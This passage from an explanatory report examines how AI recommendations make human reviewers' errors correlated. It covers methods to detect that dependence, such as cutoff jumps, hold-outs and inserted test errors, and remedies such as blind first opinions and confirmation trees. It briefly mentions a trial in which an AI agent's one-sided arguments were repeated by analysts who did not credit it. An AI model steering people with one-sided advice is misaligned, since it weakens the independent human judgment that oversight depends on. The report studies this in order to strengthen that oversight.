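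Easy cases can produce the same deficit even when reviewers use no program. Suppose independent reviewers are right 99% of the time on three-quarters of claims and 51% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 87%, and three of them split on 21% of claims, the same rate as the reviewers who share a program. They rarely disagree on the easy claims, and the hard ones are too few to make up the difference. Sasahara and colleagues therefore advise sorting cases by difficulty before looking for a deficit. But an office usually needs the right answers to tell which cases are difficult, and with those answers it could measure shared errors directly.

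Differences in skill can also distort the test's results. In a larger panel, one weak reviewer who often dissents alone can create a deficit of splits under the two-votes-a-side rule. In a panel of three, where any dissent counts, unequal accuracy raises the split rate and can hide real dependence. A larger panel with correlated errors can even split more often than an independent one. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, four advisers are all right half the time, all wrong 10% of the time, and divided two against two otherwise. Each is right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of about 0.37, but they split on 40% of questions, compared with 26% for equally accurate independent advisers.

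So far, Sasahara and colleagues have tried the method only on simulated panels. A deficit is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the program caused it.

### Shared wording and shared reasons

Many offices require a written explanation of each decision. An office that also stores the text the program displayed can compare the two. This could reveal influence that reviewers don't report, since most analysts in the Claude Code trial repeated the agent's arguments but few mentioned the agent.

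The comparison needs a baseline, because every refusal cites the same regulations and describes similar injuries. The office could compare each explanation with the program's text for a different claim of the same kind. If reviewers' explanations resemble the recommendation they saw much more than the ones they didn't see, the extra similarity probably comes from either the recommendation or the facts of the file. To help separate the two, the office can run the program on files decided before it adopted the program, and compare the output with the reviewers' explanations from that time. This shows how similar the two accounts are when the reviewer has nothing to copy.

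Shared reasons are better evidence of dependence than shared wording, but an auditor has to distinguish a shared topic from a shared opinion. Two reviewers who both discuss a claimant's back injury may have drawn opposite conclusions from it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* counted how often comments by two reviewers of a scientific paper criticized the same part of it for different reasons. This happened in 8.4% of pairs of comments by two humans, 14.8% of pairs by a human and an AI, and 20.2% of pairs by two different AI models. An auditor who counted only topics would therefore overestimate how much the humans and the AI agreed.

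A reviewer's wording can also give the wrong impression of whether she followed the program. A reviewer who judged the claim independently may paste in the program's paragraph to save typing, and one who simply followed the program may rewrite its paragraph in her own words.

Shared factual mistakes are stronger evidence of dependence than agreement alone. If the program gives the wrong date for an operation and five reviewers repeat it, they almost certainly didn't get the date from the medical records. An office can search for such mistakes with little effort, but will find them only where the program got a checkable fact wrong.

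### Jumps at a cutoff

Many programs calculate a score and recommend one decision above a cutoff and another below it. Cases just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so if decisions change abruptly there, the recommendation is a likely cause. The difference in decision rates between the two sides equals the follow rate, as with the coin-flip advice in the Claude Code trial, so the benefit office would see a jump of 70 percentage points.

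Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, applied this method to about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Pretrial officers there gave each defendant a risk score from 0 to 24 and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the state law that Stevenson had studied recommended that judges not require money bail for defendants who scored 13 or less (low or moderate risk), and made no recommendation for higher scores. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk".

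After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the cutoff than for those just above it. The recommendation changed at the cutoff, but so did the label, from moderate to high, and defendants just above the cutoff were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both of these other differences existed before the law, when judges received no recommendation and the gap was 6.5 points. Albright subtracted the earlier gap and estimated the recommendation's effect at 6.2 points. This is a relative increase of about 40%, because judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants with a score of 14.

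The law also required judges to consider the risk labels, which some may have ignored before, so some of the change could have come from the labels becoming more influential. Albright checked this at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. The jump there grew only slightly after the law, which implied that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cutoff.

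An auditor with data only from after the law would have attributed the whole 12.7 points to the recommendation, about twice its real effect. An auditor could easily make the same mistake in an office where claims above the cutoff need a supervisor's signature, because the extra work could cause a jump even if nobody trusted the program.

The Kentucky effect is far smaller than the 70-point effect in the benefit office, though the two are not quite comparable. Kentucky's judges received either a lenient recommendation or none, while the benefit office's reviewers receive one of two opposite recommendations. Both estimates apply only to cases near the cutoff, where people may be least sure of their own view. To learn whether the recommendation makes reviewers' decisions correlated, an office should check that the jump appears for many reviewers, not just one or two who always comply.

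### Changes on a date

When offices adopt a program at different times, an institution can compare those that have adopted it with those still waiting. A recession or a change in the law would affect both groups, so if decisions change only in the offices that have just adopted the program, the program is a more likely explanation. Hausman could not make this comparison for the immigration agency's software because it changed for everyone at once.

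Staggered dates can mislead if offices choose when to adopt. An office with a growing backlog may buy the program early, and the backlog may already be making its reviewers hurry. Managers may also introduce the program together with new training or targets. An auditor can check whether decisions in the two groups followed the same trend before the first office switched. The auditor can also be more confident in the result if something unrelated to the decisions set the dates, such as the order of technicians' visits.

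Updates can be more revealing than the original adoption because they often change recommendations for only some cases. Suppose a new version of the benefit office's program stops misreading seasonal work and changes nothing else. At a follow rate of 0.7, reviewers who had granted 24% of deserving claims from seasonal workers would start granting 94%, while their decisions on other claims would stay the same. If decisions at several offices shifted this way on the day each office installed the update, that would be strong evidence that their reviewers had not been judging these claims for themselves. The test requires a log of what changed in each version and when, which an office should ask for before it buys the program.

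### Errors inserted on purpose

Airports regularly test security screeners with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

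A benefit office could do something similar with old or invented claims whose right answers it knows. It would show some reviewers a wrong recommendation on each test claim and others no recommendation, and remove the claims from the system before anyone sent a letter or a payment. In the running example, reviewers would be wrong 76% of the time with the wrong recommendation and 20% of the time without one. The follow rate on bad recommendations is then

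a = (0.76 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.70

Dividing by 0.80 corrects for claims that reviewers would have got wrong anyway. If nine reviewers each decided 20 test claims, half of them with a wrong recommendation, the office could estimate this follow rate to within about 0.12, assuming little variation among the reviewers or among the test claims.

The office could also check whether reviewers miss the same errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with six AI peer reviewers. The researchers inserted errors into astrophysics papers, recorded which ones each system caught, and calculated the correlation between every pair of systems. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so systems with similar overall scores often caught different errors.

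The same calculation works for people, but it can badly understate their dependence on a recommender. If every test claim has a wrong recommendation, each reviewer in the follow-rate model has a 0.76 probability of error on every claim, and the correlation between two reviewers' errors is zero. If half the recommendations are right, the correlation is 0.51. Because the correlation depends on the tester's mix of right and wrong recommendations, the office should rely instead on the difference between error rates with and without the wrong recommendation.

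Staff may also recognize the test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and after weighting the ratings to match the airport's usual mix, 34% of the images looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Of the images that showed loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those that showed a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

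A test can also make people more careful than usual. Airports use projected threats partly for this reason, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The extra care is good for safety, but it means people may perform better during a test than on an ordinary day. An office can also insert only the kinds of mistake it has thought of, and the program's worst mistakes may be ones nobody there has noticed yet.

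### A random hold-out

The most reliable way to measure the program's influence is to hide its recommendation on a random set of real cases, called a *hold-out*, and compare the decisions on those cases with the decisions on the rest. Public agencies can do this. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment covering 4,681 cases, in which teams deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate could consult an algorithm's risk score for a random set of families but not for the others.

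Suppose the benefit office selects 1,000 claims and sends each to two reviewers, who work separately. For each claim, a random draw decides whether both reviewers see the recommendation or neither does. The program still analyzes every claim, and the office records the recommendation even when the screen hides it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. Specialists who have not seen the recommendation or the reviewers' decisions then gather any further evidence they need and settle the right answer. The running example predicts these results:

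| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the recommendation | 92.2% | 74% |
| One reviewer wrong | 13% | 20% |
| Both reviewers wrong | 6.1% | 4% |
| Error correlation | 0.39 | 0 |

The match rate with the recommendation hidden shows how often people agree with the program by their own judgment. Following it can change the result only on the other 26% of claims, so the follow rate is

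a = (0.922 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.70

This calculation doesn't use the right answers, so an office that wanted only the follow rate could skip the specialists, who are the expensive part. The error correlation does require them, because it depends on how often both reviewers are wrong:

ρ = (0.061 − 0.13²) / (0.13 × 0.87) = 0.39

In a real office, people's decisions would probably be positively correlated even with the recommendation hidden, so the program's effect is how much the correlation rises when the recommendation is shown.

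With 500 claims in each group, the office would know the follow rate to within about 0.07 and the difference between the correlations to within about 0.15. It would need four times as many claims to halve these margins. The margins are somewhat too narrow because the calculation assumes that all reviewers are alike, and a few unusual reviewers among the nine could change the result.

### Habits that carry over

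A hold-out relies on reviewers judging hidden cases as they would if the program didn't exist. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they do. In the Dane County experiment, for example, a judge who wanted to treat all defendants consistently might have ignored an assessment that was missing half the time, but come to rely on it if it had always been there. The small effect in that experiment might therefore understate the effect of using the tool in every case. An office can reduce the problem by hiding only one recommendation in twenty, though it then takes much longer to collect 500 hidden cases.

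The program can also influence decisions on the hidden cases. A reviewer who has used it for years may have learned to refuse seasonal workers, and may do so even when she sees no recommendation. The hold-out would then show little difference between shown and hidden cases, although the program had shaped her decisions on both.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes with repeated use. They propose randomizing reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never had the tool gives its immediate effect. Comparing long-time users with new ones shows how habit changes that effect, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with those who never had it shows whether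 their own judgment has changed. The design avoids the bias of randomizing cases, but its estimates are less precise. Nine reviewers would be too few to fill all the groups, but a national agency with hundreds could use it.

### Randomly varied recommendations

An office can also vary what the program recommends, as in the trial with coin-flip advice. But with real applicants, it would be hard to justify deliberately giving some of them worse advice than the program's best guess.

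Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in the admissions experiment by training two models on slightly different years of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The random draw gave some applicants the less favorable score, but nobody got a score from a model known to be worse.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The data are compatible with effects from a decrease of about 0.2 points to an increase of about 1.1. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of 1.1 points would matter to them. The experiment therefore rules out heavy reliance on the score but not a modest influence. The two scores differed by only about two points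 out of ten on average, and the officers received the score as a guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject.

Swapping similar models cannot reveal the effect of mistakes they share. If both versions of the benefit office's program misread seasonal work, reviewers will see the same wrong recommendation whichever version the draw selects. The swap can estimate how readily reviewers follow recommendations when the versions differ, but only a hold-out or a test claim can show what happens when both make the same mistake.

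### Withholding a helpful recommendation

If a recommendation helps, hiding it harms some people so that others can benefit. Suppose the benefit office normally gives each claim to one reviewer. Hiding the recommendation on 500 claims then leads to about 35 extra wrong decisions, because the error rate rises from 13% to 20%. But the hold-out helps claimants whose kind of claim the program gets wrong, because a reviewer is wrong about them 20% of the time without the recommendation and 76% of the time with it.

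Doctors usually justify randomized trials by *equipoise*, meaning they don't know which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that this argument rarely works for a risk score already in use. If the score is known to improve care, there is no equipoise, and if it doesn't improve care, there is no reason to use it. They instead justify hold-outs on the grounds that scores become less accurate as medicine and populations change, and that doctors need data from some patients unaffected by the score to update it safely. Withholding the score from a few patients can therefore prevent greater harm to many.

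Whether a hold-out is acceptable depends on what harm could occur while it runs. Chislett and colleagues compare two systems. SPARRA, a Scottish model, estimates a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year, and family doctors weigh the estimate with much else they know. Withholding it is unlikely to do immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill quickly, and Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out there indefensible even with consent. The benefit office falls between the two, because an appeal can reverse a wrong refusal but a claimant may have no income while waiting for it.

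Asking for volunteers to go without the score would respect people's choices, but it would bias the results because volunteers differ from other patients. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or districts chosen at random would treat neighbors alike, but care would then depend on where people live. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives methods for choosing the size of the hold-out by weighing the disadvantage to the people held out against the benefit of a more accurate update for everyone else.

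In the design with 1,000 claims, specialists settle the right answer to each claim, so the benefit office can avoid most of this conflict by acting on the specialists' answers instead of the reviewers'. Claimants in both groups then get the same careful decision, though they may wait longer for it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Waiting to see which decisions turn out well may not reveal the dependence, because decisions often determine which outcomes an institution can observe. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a bank's program wrongly recommends rejecting 1,000 freelancers who would have repaid their loans. If the follow rate is 0.7 and loan officers are right 80% of the time on their own, the officers reject 760 and lend to 240, all of whom repay. The bank then has records of 240 good loans, but it can't observe whether the 760 people it rejected would have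 repaid.

If the program instead recommended lending to 1,000 people who would default, the bank would see 760 defaults and quickly investigate. The bank can therefore find wrong approvals in its records, but not wrong rejections. Bail decisions have the same imbalance. Albright notes that a detained defendant can't commit a crime or miss a court date, so nobody can tell whether detention was necessary, while a released defendant who reoffends makes the judge look wrong.

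All 240 loans went to people the program would have rejected, so they give some evidence of how such applicants repay. But the officers chose whom to approve, and in a real bank they may have picked the strongest applicants, so the good results may not apply to the rest. The bank could get less biased evidence by lending small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject. If applications are assigned to officers at random, it could also compare strict and lenient officers, since lenient officers' loans show how some applicants whom strict officers would reject repay.

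Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. A doctor who sees a high risk score may treat the patient and prevent the illness, and the score then looks like a false alarm in the records. Chislett and colleagues warn that a model retrained on such records will underestimate the risk for similar patients.

When outcomes are missing, an institution can have another person judge the case again, but this person must not have seen the same recommendation. In the benefit office, an auditor who sees the program's recommendation and follows it as often as the reviewers do will agree with 47% of the reviewers' wrong decisions, compared with 20% for an auditor who hasn't seen it. On claims that the program got wrong, the figures are 76% and 20%, so the first auditor misses most of the errors that the office most needs to find. The same thing happens if an appeals officer reads the program's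 summary before the file, or if a second AI model from the same vendor marks the answers.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania avoided this problem when it evaluated a risk score for reports of child abuse. Hotline staff saw the score when they decided which reports to investigate. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the tool increased the share of investigated children who turned out to need further help, measured by whether the county opened a case or received another report within 60 days. The investigators and supervisors who decided whether to open a case did not see the score, so they could not have opened more cases just because the score was high.

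Even this measure covers only the children the county investigated. *Better Together?* reports that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

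## How to restore independent judgment

An office could end its reviewers' dependence on the program by switching it off, but each reviewer would then be wrong on 20% of claims instead of 13%. Most alternatives keep the program and change who sees its recommendation or when they see it.

### Judging separately and combining afterward

Berger and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without the AI's advice, breaks the tie. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person works only when the first two votes differ.

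If people are right with probability *p* and the program with probability *r*, then

P(tree right) = pr + p(1 − r)p + (1 − p)rp = 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928

The first term covers claims that both the reviewer and the program get right. The other two cover claims that only one of them gets right and the second reviewer decides correctly. The tree therefore gives the right decision on 92.8% of claims, compared with 87% for a reviewer who sees the recommendation and 90% for the program alone. The office needs the second reviewer on 26% of claims, so 1,000 claims require 1,260 human judgments.

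A second reviewer improves accuracy because the program is weaker on claims where it and the first reviewer disagree. When they agree, they are wrong only 2.7% of the time. When they disagree, the program is right 69% of the time and a second reviewer is right 80% of the time. On a kind of claim that the program always misreads, sending disagreements to a second reviewer leaves 36% of decisions wrong, compared with 76% when reviewers see the program's recommendation.

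The tree makes decisions worse when the program is very accurate. When two blind reviewers agree, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1, so they should overrule a program whose odds are 9 to 1. Once the program is right more than about 94% of the time, its odds exceed 16 to 1, and the office does better by following the program alone. The threshold is lower if reviewers struggle with the same claims. In the earlier example, one claim in five is hard, and reviewers err on 60% of hard claims and 10% of easy ones. The tree is then right on 89.6% of claims, slightly less than the program's 90%.

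### The tree on real decisions

Berger and colleagues used six existing datasets to calculate what the tree would have decided from judgments people had made alone about skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people, and it used 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of fifteen. But the AI alone beat the tree in all six datasets, including one where the AI was only slightly better than the average person. In five of the six, people's decisions were more correlated with each other's than with the AI's, so a second person often repeated the first one's mistake.

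Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, then compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and decides. They used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin lesions, colonoscopies and fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases.

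In these datasets, the tree gained accuracy because tie-breakers sided with the AI more often than people who saw its advice, who mostly ignored it when they disagreed. This matters for correlated errors because the tree also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people with advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people with advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree was therefore about 12 points less accurate than people with advice on cases the AI got wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

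So in an office whose staff resist the AI, the tree can spread the AI's mistakes further even as it raises average accuracy. The benefit office's reviewers resist much less, and there the tree reduces the spread of mistakes. This advantage depends on good tie-breakers. If the tie-breakers rejected a wrong recommendation only 47% of the time, the tree would be wrong on 62% of misread claims instead of 36%, and its overall accuracy would drop to 90.2%.

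The tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews. People could identify these only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was almost guessing. An office should therefore reserve its most accurate people for breaking ties. People in the least accurate third did 17 points better than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the ties, but about one point worse when the tie-breaker was another weak performer.

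The office can also adjust which errors the tree makes. The more claims the program votes to grant, the more often a refusal needs two people. At the extreme, the program votes to grant every claim, so two blind reviewers must agree to refuse one. The office then wrongly refuses 4% of deserving claims but grants 36% of the claims it should refuse.

These results come from recombining old judgments. People who know that someone else will settle disputes may decide less carefully, and a reviewer who privately asks a chatbot is no longer blind.

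### A first opinion that people can change

One remedy is to have each reviewer record an opinion before seeing the recommendation, then let her revise that opinion afterward. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, the use of interface designs that make people think before they accept advice.

In an early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people followed an AI's wrong suggestions less often when they didn't see them immediately. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, participants in these last three groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately.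 The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

The forcing designs did not raise overall accuracy. On questions the AI got wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing design, 8% with an immediate suggestion and 49% with no AI.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of having professionals record their own opinion before seeing an AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. Those who answered first matched the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others. The difference looks small because most findings were plainly absent. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. At that cutoff,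 the radiologists' chance of reporting the finding jumped by 24 percentage points if they saw the flag from the start and by 11 points if they had answered first.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI also agreed less with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.49, compared with 0.55 for those who saw the AI first. Radiologists who had earlier labeled the images for the benchmark had a kappa of 0.44. Answering first therefore seems to have removed about half of the extra agreement, though this estimate is rough because there were so few radiologists.

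Answering first did not take noticeably longer, but it made the radiologists stubborn. They changed their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the radiologists, so they probably rejected a good deal of useful advice.

The most discouraging recent result comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. The study tested whether giving a first opinion protects doctors from an AI that is breaking down. Its 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy in the experiment was 90% on the first ten recordings,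 then 60%, then 50%, then zero. Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they answered, and the rest gave a first opinion that they could revise afterward.

As the AI failed, participants' final answers became less accurate, but their first opinions did not. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had given a first opinion had a correct final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had not. With 24 people in each group, the size of that gap is uncertain, but the study found no benefit from giving a first opinion. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable.

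Participants also became less confident in their first opinions, even though these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Another small experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), fits this explanation. Its 27 participants disagreed with an AI 206 times and were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they had been more confident in their own (odds ratio 0.58). A first opinion may protect people from an occasional bad recommendation, but less from a long run of them that lowers their confidence.

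### Counting the first opinion

Recording a first opinion changes nothing in the follow-rate model if reviewers revise it just as readily. If a reviewer switches to the program's answer on 70% of the claims where she disagrees with it, she still ends up wrong with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 when the program is wrong. The panel of nine is still wrong on 9.6% of claims.

But the office now has nine blind opinions on file. If it counts those and ignores the revisions, the majority is wrong on 2.0% of claims. It can do better by giving the program a vote. The program's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and each reviewer's are 4 to 1, so the program's vote should count as about 1.6 reviewer votes (because 4^1.6 ≈ 9). This is enough to overturn a 5–4 majority but no larger one. With this rule, the panel is wrong on 1.1% of claims. If the reviewers see the recommendation before they vote, the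 panel is wrong almost nine times as often.

The right weight depends on how much the reviewers' own errors overlap. If they err on 60% of hard claims and 10% of easy ones, as in the earlier example, the same rule gets 10.6% of claims wrong, which is worse than the program alone. With reviewers like these, an office should follow the program unless at least eight of the nine disagree with it, which lowers the error rate to 5.1%. To choose a rule, the office needs the reviewers' blind opinions on a sample of claims whose right answers it knows.

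Managers should also expect much more visible disagreement when panel members judge blind. In the follow-rate model, at least two of the nine dissent on 16% of claims when everyone sees the recommendation, and on 56% when everyone judges blind. Sasahara and colleagues stress that such splits don't mean the panel has failed, because even an ideal panel of independent advisers will often look divided. A manager who treats unanimity as a sign of quality might abandon blind voting even though it is working.

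Reviewers who vote blind can still learn from the program on other cases. In one part of *Tool and Trainer?*, participants diagnosed 15 cancer cases with AI help and then 15 more alone. On the second set, their collective diagnosis was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for people who had never had AI help, and they shared fewer errors (18.4 against 31.9 on the study's measure). But reviewers who practiced with a program that misreads seasonal work could repeat its mistake in a blind vote.

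### Blind second reviewers

Many offices already have a second person check the first one's decision, but the check is much weaker if the second person sees the program's recommendation. If the tie-breaker in the confirmation tree sees the recommendation and follows it 70% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls from 92.8% to 90.8%. On claims the program gets wrong, the tree's error rate rises from 36% to 81%, because the program now influences two of the three votes.

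Forensic scientists have a stricter procedure called *sequential unmasking*, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008. An examiner analyzes the sample from the crime scene and records her findings before she sees the suspect's sample, so that she can't read its features into the evidence. She then receives other information in stages. The fingerprint rule that the FBI adopted after the Mayfield case follows the same principle.

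In the benefit office, a second reviewer would read the original file and record a decision before seeing the program's recommendation. She would then see the first reviewer's reasons. She could still change her mind, for example if the first reviewer had noticed a document she missed, but the office would keep her original decision on record and know what changed her mind. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues is indirect evidence that this order matters.

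The main drawback is that the second reviewer must read the whole file, which usually takes longer than checking a colleague's reasoning. The procedure also fails if the second reviewer can tell what the first reviewer decided or what the program recommended. If the office sends only refusals for a second review, every second reviewer knows the claim was refused. The office can prevent this by mixing in some claims that the first reviewer granted. The program's recommendation can also be revealed by, for example, a summary it puts on the first page or passages it highlights in support of a refusal, so the second reviewer should get the documents as the claimant sent them.

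### Different recommenders for different staff

An office could also give its reviewers different programs, so that no single program's mistakes reach everyone. Suppose nine reviewers are split evenly among three programs, and each program is right on 90% of claims and followed 70% of the time. If the programs' errors were independent, the nine reviewers would be equivalent to about 5.1 independent ones, up from 2.2 with a single program. If the errors had a correlation of 0.36, which is within the range measured between AI models, the nine would be equivalent to about 3.4.

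Shared errors in fertilizer advice can add up to a regional problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, Belgaid (2026) modeled the effect of spreading nine types of algorithm across farms in five Moroccan cereal systems, with a limit on how much accuracy the average farm could give up. This reduced the modeled cost to society by 11 to 42%, depending on the crop. Giving every algorithm an equal share also reduced the cost, but it broke the accuracy limit for every crop because some algorithms were too inaccurate. The benefit shrank when the algorithms' errors were highly dependent. These figures come from a model with illustrative settings, not from farms that tried this approach.

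The choice of models matters as well as their number. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, somewhat more applicants got no interviews when all firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when firms used randomly chosen ones.

When each claim goes to a single reviewer, using different programs spreads the errors around without reducing them. If only one of the three programs misreads seasonal work, a seasonal worker's chance of a wrong decision is 76% with a reviewer who uses that program and 6% with the others. This is unfair to people with identical claims. But a seasonal worker who reapplies and gets a randomly chosen reviewer has a 71% chance of a correct decision, compared with 24% if everyone uses the faulty program. The gap between reviewers also helps the office find the fault, if it assigns claims at random and compares the groups.

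### Lotteries for close cases

Suppose five employers use one ranking and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. Someone who narrowly misses the cutoff gets no interviews, though the ranking may be too crude to separate her from those just above. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that organizations should settle such cases by lottery. In one version, the strongest applicants get half the interviews, and a lottery among those nearest the cutoff fills the rest. Someone near the cutoff then has about an even chance with each employer. If the five employers draw separately, her chance of getting no interviews is about 3%.

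In simulations, a lottery that reduced the average quality of those selected by about 2% cut the share of people rejected by every organization by more than 20%. Another test used Swiss records from 2003 to allocate job-search help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cutoff made the selection only 0.8% less accurate. The loss in accuracy was small because the predictions were already weak. Even without a lottery, only about 63% of those selected would have stayed unemployed that long.

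Research funders already use lotteries. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, report that New Zealand's Health Research Council began using them in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. But they prove that a funder who knows all the relevant probabilities can always do at least as well without a lottery. They defend lotteries for funders who don't know these probabilities and want to limit how bad the outcome could be.

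This proof doesn't refute Jain and colleagues, whose main concern is fairness to applicants. They argue that someone with a slightly weaker claim to a scarce good should still have some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people without jobs, but they accept that it can leave fewer people with any chance of getting one. A lottery directly addresses that problem.

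Lotteries are better suited to allocating places on a training course than disability benefits. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court should judge each defendant on the evidence instead of comparing defendants. The same reasoning applies to someone who is legally entitled to a benefit. A lottery near the cutoff also doesn't help people whom the program wrongly ranks near the bottom, who may be the victims of its worst mistakes. If several employers buy the lottery from one vendor, they need to make sure the vendor doesn't use the same random draw for all of them.

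### The best case for each side

A program can also support a decision without recommending one, by presenting the strongest argument for refusing a claim and the strongest for granting it. In the Claude Code trial, analysts heard a strong case for one method and often didn't ask about the other. A two-sided display would at least show them the alternative.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's judgments improved when they heard a debate. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, participants were much more likely to keep a correct answer when a single AI adviser sided with them. Both results suggest that people resist bad advice better when they also hear an opposing view.

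This resistance may make reviewers less accurate. If the two arguments seem equally good, a reviewer has to rely on her own judgment, which is right 80% of the time instead of 87%. That loss is acceptable for a panel of nine but not for a reviewer who works alone. A two-sided display could also make a one-sided claim look evenly balanced.

The same program still writes both arguments. If it handles seasonal work poorly, it may leave the same fact out of both, or write a weak case for the side it would not have recommended. An office can test for this by having experienced reviewers write the opposing case on a sample of claims and checking whether decisions change. It should also vary which argument comes first, in case reviewers favor the one they read first or last.

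### Records of who saw what

The other remedies change how people decide, but an office can also keep its current process and interpret agreement more carefully. To do this, it needs to record for each signature whether the signer had already seen the program's recommendation or a colleague's decision, and which version of the program was in use.

For example, suppose a file contains the program's recommendation to refuse, three refusals from reviewers who saw it, and one from a reviewer who didn't. If the claim was equally likely to deserve either outcome, the odds in favor of refusal are

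9 × 1.24³ × 4 ≈ 68 to 1

If the blind reviewer had instead granted the claim, the odds would be 9 × 1.24³ / 4, or about 4 to 1. Without the record, a supervisor would see three refusals and one dissent in this second case, and could not tell that the dissent deserves more weight than the three refusals together.

The multipliers come from the running example, and a real office would have to estimate its own, for instance from a hold-out. A simpler rule that needs no estimates is to count everyone who saw the recommendation together as one opinion and each blind reviewer as a separate one. This slightly undervalues the people who saw it, but the error is small compared with the error from counting each of them in full.

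Records of what the software showed each reviewer may help, since most people in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment corrected for overlapping reports once they noticed the overlap. But these records can't show whether a reviewer read or believed what was displayed, and they won't include advice she got from a chatbot on her phone. If managers use the log to rank staff by independence, reviewers may also start to disagree just to appear independent.

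### Which remedy suits which work

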